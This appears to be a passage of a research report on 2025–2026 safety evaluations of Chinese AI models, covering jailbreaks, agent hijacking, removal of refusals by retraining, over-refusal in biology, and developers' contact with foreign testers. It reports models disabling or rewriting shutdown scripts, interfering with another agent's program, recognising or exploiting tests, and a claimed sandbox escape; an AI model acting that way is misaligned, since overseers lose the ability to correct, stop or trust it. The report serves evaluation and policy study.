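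The first broad independent study of a Moonshot model's safety came in April 2026. Researchers from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in California, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a summary of the study published on a website for programmers, K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests for dangerous material. It was also more likely to cooperate with misuse, to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt and to flatter the user.

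This evidence is useful because the researchers compared models of similar ability, which the tests of early 2025 mostly could not do. Some of the researchers belonged to a programme run by Anthropic, Moonshot's competitor, but other universities and institutes shared the work. The summarised results include no earlier Kimi model, so they place K2.5 behind its American rivals without showing whether Moonshot had improved since K2.

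### DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, again covering only ability and cost. On nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI reported no tests of refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking, which had produced some of its most striking results for DeepSeek seven months earlier.

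Within weeks, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. However, 98% to 100% of their attacks succeeded, including one that had been public since the previous model, V3.2. The study came from FAR.AI, which had criticised R1's guardrails in early 2025.

The perfect score on direct requests suggests that DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro to refuse dangerous questions much more consistently than R1 did. But the training seems to have covered only questions asked directly. A developer can take the prompts people posted about its previous model and test the next one against them in an afternoon, so V4 Pro's failure to resist a known attack is harder to excuse than a failure to resist a new one.

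In June, Neo Research, a small AI safety laboratory, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a well-known jailbreak, about three years old, worked on V4 Pro but not on the other two. The result places DeepSeek behind Alibaba and Moonshot on a very basic defence. It does not show that Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6 would resist a new attack, because a developer can easily train a model to recognise one famous prompt.

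Hosting may also partly explain Alibaba's success. The company has kept its Max models closed and offers them through its own service, where a filter could have caught the jailbreak. In late 2025, the China Media Project used a jailbreak of about the same age to get harmful answers from the earlier Qwen3-Max. If it was the same jailbreak, Alibaba had fixed the problem by June, either in the model or in the service hosting it.

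Ubicloud, a cloud provider, got a similar ranking in July. Three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts and resisted every attempt with two automated jailbreak methods. Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron were within 1.4 points of Claude on the familiar benchmarks, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was evidently the exception. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence on its own, but Ubicloud's results match Neo Research's on which developer was behind.

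Neo Research's main subject was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, described a scenario as probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores can rise without any change in how it treats real users. This is a bigger problem for staged scenarios, such as one in which an agent learns it is about to be replaced, than for jailbreak tests, because a model that writes usable instructions for an attack has failed whether or not it thought it was being tested.

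### GLM-5.2

CAISI examined safeguards again in July 2026, this time with mixed results. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with about the same hacking ability as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

GLM-5.2's best results came in the hijacking tests. CAISI placed the model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and planted hostile instructions in them. It combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places, and for each combination used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on that model in a trial run. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept searching for new attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking the other open-weight models, but fewer than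 hijacking the American closed ones.

The second result is less certain than the first because it covers only one malicious task and one hiding place, over five runs. CAISI's judgment that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models seems about right. The result is still the clearest sign in any of these tests that a Chinese developer had made a model safer for people who use it as an agent.

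To test for misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed. Some tests count a jailbreak as a success even when the answer is vague or confused and gives the attacker little help.

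GLM-5.2's refusals disappeared when CAISI gave it tasks to carry out instead of questions to answer. In each of ten tasks from ExploitBench, an agent gets a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 was allowed up to 300 messages per task and never refused. Zero refusals in ten tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, but even at that rate an attacker could start again after a refusal.

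CAISI's explanation is that the ExploitBench tasks, which defenders also do routinely, are not framed as openly malicious. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to refuse requests that state a bad purpose, which a competent attacker would leave out.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much it wrote, but not whether its answers were correct.

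The American models had an advantage in these comparisons. CAISI tested them with their service-level safeguards, including filters for dangerous subjects, because that is how the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights with no filter added. As in the Spanish comparison of R1 with o3-mini, the results therefore don't show which developer trains refusals better. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own API might have given different results.

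CAISI also found that Z.ai had reported no figures of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, even though its model had better defences than its Chinese competitors'.

### When refusals get in the way

More refusals are not always an improvement, particularly in biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, describes putting a question about preparing clinical samples for DNA analysis to two Claude models and four open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, and scored Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The researcher also complains that an earlier Claude model refused to explain the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed dangerous viruses.

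One question graded by one expert provides little evidence about the models' general quality. It does show the drawback of a low compliance rate in a test like CAISI's, where refusing a hospital scientist lowers the score as much as refusing a bioterrorist. Ideally, a test of sensitive questions would be paired with one of ordinary questions on the same subject, as XSTest pairs safe and unsafe requests.

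Some companies advertise that a model does not refuse cybersecurity work. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* promotes the August version of V4 Pro, which Fireworks hosts, by reporting that the model refused none of 840 security tasks. Customers who pay for such work give developers a reason not to train models to refuse it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

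Most of the assessment covers how well K3 performed once it had started. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

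The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

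These results do not compare K3's refusals with those of other models. The institutes switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and they ran only a few tests on K3 because of the way it was hosted. They also did not report testing K3 on openly malicious questions. GLM-5.2 had refused most of these, and K3 may well do the same.

In August, a researcher publishing as Anzen Research released an audit of K3 that dealt with the hosting problem by testing the model both on Moonshot's filtered service and from the unfiltered weights. The researcher warns that some of the refusal figures reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. The same warning applies to any test of K3 from before the weights came out, when testers could not run the model on their own machines. UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for hacking ability that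 summer and planned to repeat those tests on K3 once it could get the weights.

### DeepSeek's later versions of V4

DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro on 13 August 2026 and V4.1 Flash-1017, an update of its smaller model, on 17 October. Two groups in Beijing tested them and compared them with earlier versions of V4.

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public API. They mainly tested whether an agent would exceed its instructions or evade oversight, with less attention to misuse. AsiaOne reported that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools. But when it was only warned that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. With an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a long task, it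 also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that V4.1 Flash was trying to finish its work and could be told not to, which is less worrying than resisting regardless of instructions. However, Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise the tests.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, is the most useful single test of whether DeepSeek's models became safer. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, designed and ran the tests. Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested the August version with and without guardrails around the model. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16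 of dangerous abilities, 13 of how the model tends to behave, and 7 of resistance to attack. They covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

Concordia AI found that the August version was substantially safer than the April one. For example, it was more reluctant to help persuade people on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse there than the other models. With guardrails, it was at least as safe overall as the comparable open-weight models.

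It remained vulnerable to attack. Jailbreaks that adapted to its answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The two ranges cover different subjects, so they can't be subtracted, but a gain of 18 points in the worst case still leaves much unprotected. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) likewise reported Concordia AI's warning that the gains since April depended on safeguards that skilled attackers could bypass.

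When tested without guardrails, the August version rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails, the rate was 12%. Concordia AI urged caution about this result because the model very often recognised the shutdown test as a test. Concordia AI also saw the model looking up answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, though this amounted to a real shortcut in only a few cases.

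The August version was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas of dangerous ability. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with practical laboratory problems. Le Monde Informatique notes that this does not show it could assist with every stage of making a biological weapon. Concordia AI pointed out that a weaker model that anyone can misuse may do more harm than a stronger one with a good filter.

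### Why the results form no single trend

It is tempting to put these figures in a row, starting with 94% for R1-0528 in September 2025 and ending with GLM-5.2's low compliance the following July. The tests differed too much for that. Four of those that used jailbreaks show how much the conditions varied:

| Test | Where the Chinese model ran | Attack | Other models in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
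| CAISI, September 2025 | Downloaded weights | A common jailbreak | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | DeepSeek's API | Three attacks, one already public | None |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Downloaded weights | The best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | Opus and GPT-5.5 with filters; DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | API, with and without guardrails | Jailbreaks that adapted to the model | V4 Pro (April), GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol |

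Jailbreaks that adapt to the model are a harder test than a single common one. If the attacks get stronger and their success rate stays the same, the models have improved, though this isn't visible from the success rates alone.

CAISI also used newer American models for comparison over time. It measured DeepSeek's models against Opus 4 in 2025 and GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.8 in 2026, so a Chinese developer could make progress and still be as far behind as before. The American models ran with their filters off in the test of Kimi K3, but with them on in the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2.

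The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. R1 scored 47% on HarmBench in HELM's run and 35% in DeepSeek's own run without the filter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment from early July and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. Differences of this size matter little beside a gap like 94% against 8%, but they are as large as many of the improvements a developer might hope to show from one version to the next.

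### Comparisons that hold the test constant

A change in the models shows up most clearly when one tester puts an older and a newer version through the same test. DeepSeek is the only one of the four developers for which these studies provide a series of such pairs:

| Versions compared | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (January to August 2025) | CAISI | Even the most secure complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
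| V3.2 and V4 Pro (December 2025 to April 2026) | Struppek and colleagues | A public jailbreak for the old model worked unchanged on the new one |
| V4 Pro, April and August 2026 | Concordia AI | Substantially safer, but still weak against adaptive jailbreaks |
| Earlier V4 models and V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | Fangcun AI | Safer in several agent tests; shutdown problem remained |

Together, the studies suggest that DeepSeek made little progress against jailbreaks between R1 and the first version of V4, then made its models noticeably safer within a few months of 2026. The evidence for the later improvement is weaker because it comes from two studies, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and some of the improvement may come from guardrails rather than the model weights. Still, the two Beijing groups worked separately on different models and both found improvement.

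CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in the same way, from downloaded weights without filters, and GLM-5.2 did best on the tests of hijacking, jailbreaks and biology. Neo Research found that Alibaba's and Moonshot's models resisted one old jailbreak better than DeepSeek's. These results show that other Chinese developers could build models that were harder to misuse than DeepSeek's, but not whether Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba had improved, because none of the tests included one of their models from early 2025.

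Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that puts many companies' models through the same tests. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, refusal rates across the industry barely improved from one year to the next. In a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Slow progress was therefore common, though DeepSeek's record up to the spring of 2026 was especially poor.

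### Removing safeguards from downloaded weights

All the scores for open-weight models are for the versions their developers released, but someone who has the weights can change them. CAISI called its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had tried only prompts.

In the Kimi K2.5 study, one tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours of work to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its main abilities. Because K2.5 had initially refused every one of those requests, the original safety test could not have shown how easily its refusals could be removed. FAR.AI had shown the same weakness in R1 and several American models in early 2025, and no test since then suggests that any of the four Chinese developers has found a remedy.

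Developers usually add refusals near the end of training, after the model has learned the dangerous material. A little more training can therefore suppress the refusals and leave the knowledge in place.

A developer could instead keep the dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes this as one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, because restoring the missing knowledge often takes far more computing than undoing refusals. The institute tested filtering on models of proteins, not chatbots. Filtering removed the targeted ability and spared others, but further training could sometimes restore that ability. Alibaba and DeepSeek both say they filter their training data, but neither has described filtering out the kind of biology or hacking knowledge these tests covered.

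If an attacker can retrain a model, its capability scores are a better guide to the danger than its refusal scores. CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 are therefore relevant to misuse, even though they did not test safeguards. Trained refusals still matter for people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model, and for companies that want to offer it to customers.

DeepSeek cannot recall the old weights, so the safer August version of V4 Pro protects only those who switch to it, and attackers have no reason to switch.

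## Contact between Chinese developers and foreign evaluators

CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 and tested them on its own computers, so neither company had to agree to the tests or know about them. The number of foreign tests is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers cooperate with foreign testers. A developer cooperates when it gives a tester something it could have withheld, such as an answer to a question or early access to a model.

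The table lists forms of contact, starting with the one that asks least of the developer.

| Form of contact | The four Chinese developers, January 2025 to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foreigners test a public model without the developer's help | All four |
| Reply to a foreign tester's published findings | No known example |
| Answers to a foreign questionnaire | Z.ai, twice |
| Access for outside testers before release | Z.ai, for a Chinese state body; no known foreign example |
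| Standing agreement with a foreign institute | No known example |

Contact between Chinese developers and foreign evaluators may have occurred even though there is no known example. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI and UK AISI prefer to keep some of their findings private, and they could do the same with a Chinese company.

### Testing without permission

Testers who need nothing from the developer can publish whatever they find, but they usually test a model only after its release, as with R1. OpenAI requires outside testers to get its approval before they publish pre-release test results.

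News reports can make such a test look like official contact. In August 2026, an American company called Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for testing software) that came from UK AISI. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described this as an escape from a British government testing environment. But according to a Ukrainian news report, *Китайський штучний інтелект Кімі пройшов кібертестування* (Сизов, 2026), Frontier Security had run the test itself with sandbox software that UK AISI gives away. Neither UK AISI nor Moonshot had to be involved.

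### How CAISI and UK AISI reached Kimi K3

The official test of Kimi K3 is harder to classify. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch but before the planned release of the weights. They must therefore have used a copy that someone else was hosting or received the weights early. They did not say which, and they did not mention any help from Moonshot.

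The evaluators most likely used Moonshot's service, as any customer could. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, which probably would not have happened if they had had their own copy of the weights. They did not explain the limits, but a shortage of computing power may have caused them, since Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions by 20 July because it could not meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

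The institutes also tested the American closed models with their service-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's consent. They reported no such arrangement for K3, so there is no evidence that Moonshot took part, although a private arrangement remains possible. The public could already use K3, so the assessment does not count as pre-release access.

Filters on a public service can block answers that testers need. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, a later Anzen Research study (Agarwal, 2026), found that the version hosted by Moonshot returned empty answers to 93.1% of the biology questions that the audit classed as benign. Agarwal attributed this to Moonshot's filter because the model rarely refused harmless requests when run from the downloaded weights. Moonshot could have switched the filter off for a tester it was working with.

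### Replies to findings

Agarwal asked Moonshot for a reply on 6 August, four days before the date on the audit, and promised to add any response word for word. A copy of the audit from 26 August still listed the response as pending. This is weak evidence that Moonshot was unwilling to reply, because a large company may not have noticed a request from a small research group.

According to The Straits Times, a Moonshot representative did not immediately comment on Frontier Security's test, but this means only that no answer came before the deadline. UK AISI did not immediately respond about the test either. Krywko notes that Moonshot also did not respond for an article about K3 in *Scientific American*.

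DeepSeek did answer the *Nature* referees, but they had a say in whether its paper was published. Agarwal and the security companies had no comparable leverage. On a separate subject, Alibaba and Z.ai have also publicly denied US allegations that they have ties to the Chinese military, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026.

Developers can also invite criticism through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around their safeguards. A bounty gives researchers somewhere to send a jailbreak and some assurance that the company will read it. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many harmful questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one in biology. The institute found no public bug bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

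### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Companies can answer a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute before its reviewers grade them for the AI Safety Index. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions both covered DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but not Moonshot. Of the three, only Z.ai answered, and it did so both times. Among the American companies, Meta did not answer for the December edition, and xAI did not answer for the July one.

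In December, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry, to test GLM-4.6 for "general safety issues" before release. Z.ai said it had given outside testers access to a version of the model without safety training or filters and set no limit on the number of queries. It also said it kept no record of their prompts or the model's answers, and that they could publish their findings after release without its approval.

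As written, these terms were more generous than OpenAI's, and the institute praised Z.ai for letting testers publish without censorship. But permission to publish helps the public only if the tester names the model. CAICT has usually published anonymised results, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and the security of coding models. Outsiders may therefore have learned nothing about GLM-4.6 from the arrangement.

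For the July 2026 edition, Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. This answer was probably about GLM-5. The printed questionnaire still lists GLM-4.6, but that would contradict Z.ai's December answer. The institute applied the July answer to GLM-5, and OpenAI's answers in the same survey were about GPT-5.5, which is also newer than the model listed for it. If Z.ai was describing GLM-5, it commissioned an outside test for one model but not for its next flagship. The question covers only tests that the company commissioned, so a regulator may still have required one.

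Z.ai's grade for risk assessment fell from D+ in December to F in July. The Future of Life Institute did not attribute the fall to Z.ai's survey answer that it had commissioned no test, and the reviewers also considered other evidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not answer the survey, also got an F. A company that admits it commissioned no test can therefore get the same grade as one that doesn't answer, which gives companies that haven't answered little reason to start.

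Z.ai's other answers suggest that its closest outside contacts are with Chinese authorities. It said it has a written policy of telling a regulator if a model proves too dangerous to release, while OpenAI said it had no such written policy. Z.ai also said it has a 24-hour line to the relevant government agencies.

### Early access and standing agreements

OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI early versions of GPT-5.5. It also gave UK AISI unpublished details of its safeguards, including the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. Anthropic gave UK AISI versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before release, with full access to the model's reasoning, to test whether the model would act against its developers' intentions.

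No Chinese developer is known to have given either institute anything similar. The July index found no public mention of outside testing before release for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. UK AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes collaborations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft but none with a Chinese developer, although it does include tests of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

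DeepSeek came closest to pre-release testing by a foreign group when it commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro, but Concordia AI is based in Beijing, and its report came out about three months after the model. The commission shows that DeepSeek would pay an outside group to examine its model and accept the publication of unflattering results, but not that it would give a foreign group the same access or wait for the results before a release.

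Testers without an agreement can also lose access to American models. Agarwal used OpenAI's models for comparison and to grade answers, and reported that OpenAI revoked the account key for "prohibitive biological use" after it was used for the audit's biology questions. No results seem to have been lost, but the revocation shows that an ordinary customer account is a poor basis for testing dangerous subjects, whichever country the developer is in.

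### International meetings and Concordia AI

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, before R1's release. Since then, Chinese academics and policy groups have been more visible at international safety meetings than the four developers.

Concordia AI arranges much of the contact between Chinese developers and foreign evaluators. In early 2026 it joined two Tsinghua University institutes, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Oxford research groups in hosting a workshop on AI crises alongside the Munich Security Conference. The workshop was a Track II meeting, where experts talk without officially representing their governments. Concordia AI also joined panels at the AI Impact Summit in India and helped run a workshop in Paris on managing the risks of open-weight models. *AI Safety in China* names no developer among the hosts of either workshop.

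Concordia AI explains Chinese policy to foreigners in English, knows foreign researchers, and has worked for DeepSeek. It is therefore well placed to pass on a request from a foreign tester, but there is no public example of it arranging access to a Chinese model for one.

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, joined a new United Nations scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, and Wang has run a provincial research laboratory since 2023, so his membership is not evidence of Alibaba's participation. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI by late 2025. The institute nevertheless urged both DeepSeek and Alibaba to take part in voluntary international standards.

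On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that promises some outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that China did not sign. A Chinese company could still have signed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did so although the US did not.

### Obstacles to joint testing

CAISI's official tasks include evaluating "adversary AI systems", and the US commerce secretary used its first DeepSeek evaluation to declare American AI dominant. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI early access to a model would be helping a foreign government publicise the model's weaknesses, and might have to explain that decision to its own government.

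A Chinese company could reasonably worry that a model it gave to UK AISI would also reach the US government. UK AISI announced in April 2024 that it and its American counterpart had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. UK AISI would otherwise seem an easier partner, since its job is not to promote American AI.

Export controls add a legal risk. The US Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to send it goods or technology covered by the controls. The listing does not stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.2 or publishing test results. But an American research group that wanted to send Z.ai unpublished technical details of an attack might need legal advice first, and could decide it was simpler to publish without contacting the company.

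If CAISI tested an unreleased model on a Chinese company's servers, it would also have to send confidential questions about weapons or hacking through them. Z.ai says it does not keep records of such questions, but a foreign government cannot easily check this. The institutes can avoid the problem by downloading the weights after release, which gives them a reason to wait instead of asking for early access.

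The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. China treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, while the US called the new scientific panel "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence".

One Chinese proposal would avoid some of these difficulties. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, became chair of a new AI safety group at China's main AI standards body. At the group's first meeting, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. A Chinese tester could then test a Chinese developer's model, and foreign governments would accept the results without getting early access to the model.

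This would work only if both sides tested for similar dangers and published enough detail for the other to check. CAICT moved towards the first condition in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and foreign governments cannot judge a particular model from anonymised results.

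## Written risk frameworks, from the 2024 pledges to DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

A safety test can stop a release only if the company is prepared to act on a bad result. In a risk framework, a company commits in advance to doing so. In May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, Z.ai promised to write one. DeepSeek had promised less, but on 3 December 2026 it published the first known framework from any of the four developers.

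### The pledges of 2024

Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at an international AI summit in Seoul. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the sixteen signers. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

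The signers agreed to red-team their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models could and could not do. Each company would also set red lines and decide what to do if a model reached one. They were to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, but no framework from Z.ai is known from that time.

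In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a similar set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as new to such pledges, so Z.ai apparently signed both sets.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | 17 Chinese companies |
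| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about abilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Red lines, and steps to take if a model crosses one | The main subject | Not a focus |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Safety measures for open-source releases | No specific promise | A specific promise |
| Official support | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry |

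Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. Singer suggests that the Chinese version put less weight on red lines because Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Both sets of promises were voluntary, but the Chinese set carried unusual weight. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, announced the promises, which came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups had drawn up recommendations and a pledge that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably expect some of the promises to become law.

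DeepSeek signed this pledge about a month before it released R1, so the criticism of R1 can't have prompted it. DeepSeek published no safety tests with R1, even though it had just promised to be open about its models' limitations.

DeepSeek may have privately evaluated frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most advanced models might create. Digitimes reported in September 2025 that the company had completed such an evaluation, citing unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Other experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies keep quiet about such risks because the authorities watch closely and bad news could damage market confidence.

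### The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework

The most detailed Chinese framework came from outside the four companies. The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025 and version 2.0 in 2026. The framework did not bind any developer, but a company could adopt its red lines instead of writing its own.

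Version 2.0 has five red lines in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Chemical and biological weapons probably have one red line each, which would explain the fifth. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha, each red line depends on where the model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

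A model could stay below a red line on a website and cross it as a download, even though its abilities are the same in both cases. Suppose it can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. A criminal gang might get little out of it on a website with a filter, user logs and a way to close accounts. If the gang downloaded the weights, it could run the model for as long as it liked without anyone watching.

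This defines a red line more usefully than a benchmark score alone, but it is harder to apply. Evaluators can measure how often a model writes a working exploit, but they have to estimate how many gangs would use it, how skilled those gangs are and what they could have done without it.

### DeepSeek's policy and its status

DeepSeek published its *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026, in the transparency section of its website. The 12-page document summarises an internal framework, which may contain more. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", which suggests DeepSeek may have had a legal motive.

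观察者网 compared the page on the two days and found that DeepSeek had removed the file from its website by 4 December. DeepSeek is not known to have explained why, and it may have withdrawn the policy, begun to revise it or moved the file. There is little doubt about the policy's contents, because several news organisations had already described them in detail.

The policy covers four risks:

- Cyberattacks: the model could help carry out attacks on a large scale.
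- Chemical and biological risks: the model could make it easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use a weapon.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway people who make very important decisions.
- Loss of control: people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model.

DeepSeek's loss-of-control category included self-replication, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and building or improving AI systems without human direction, according to 赵 (2026) in the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

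DeepSeek had mostly avoided these subjects in its earlier publications. The four risks still do not include agent hijacking, although it was one of the main weaknesses CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models. This may be because hijacking usually harms individual users and the policy is about harm to society as a whole.

For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. To illustrate the difference between ability and inclination, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but does not tend to from one that does (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

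The distinction between a model's ability and its inclination is sensible for loss of control, where the danger comes from what the model does by itself. It is less reassuring for misuse of open weights, because an attacker can retrain the model to change its inclination while keeping its ability.

### Three tiers

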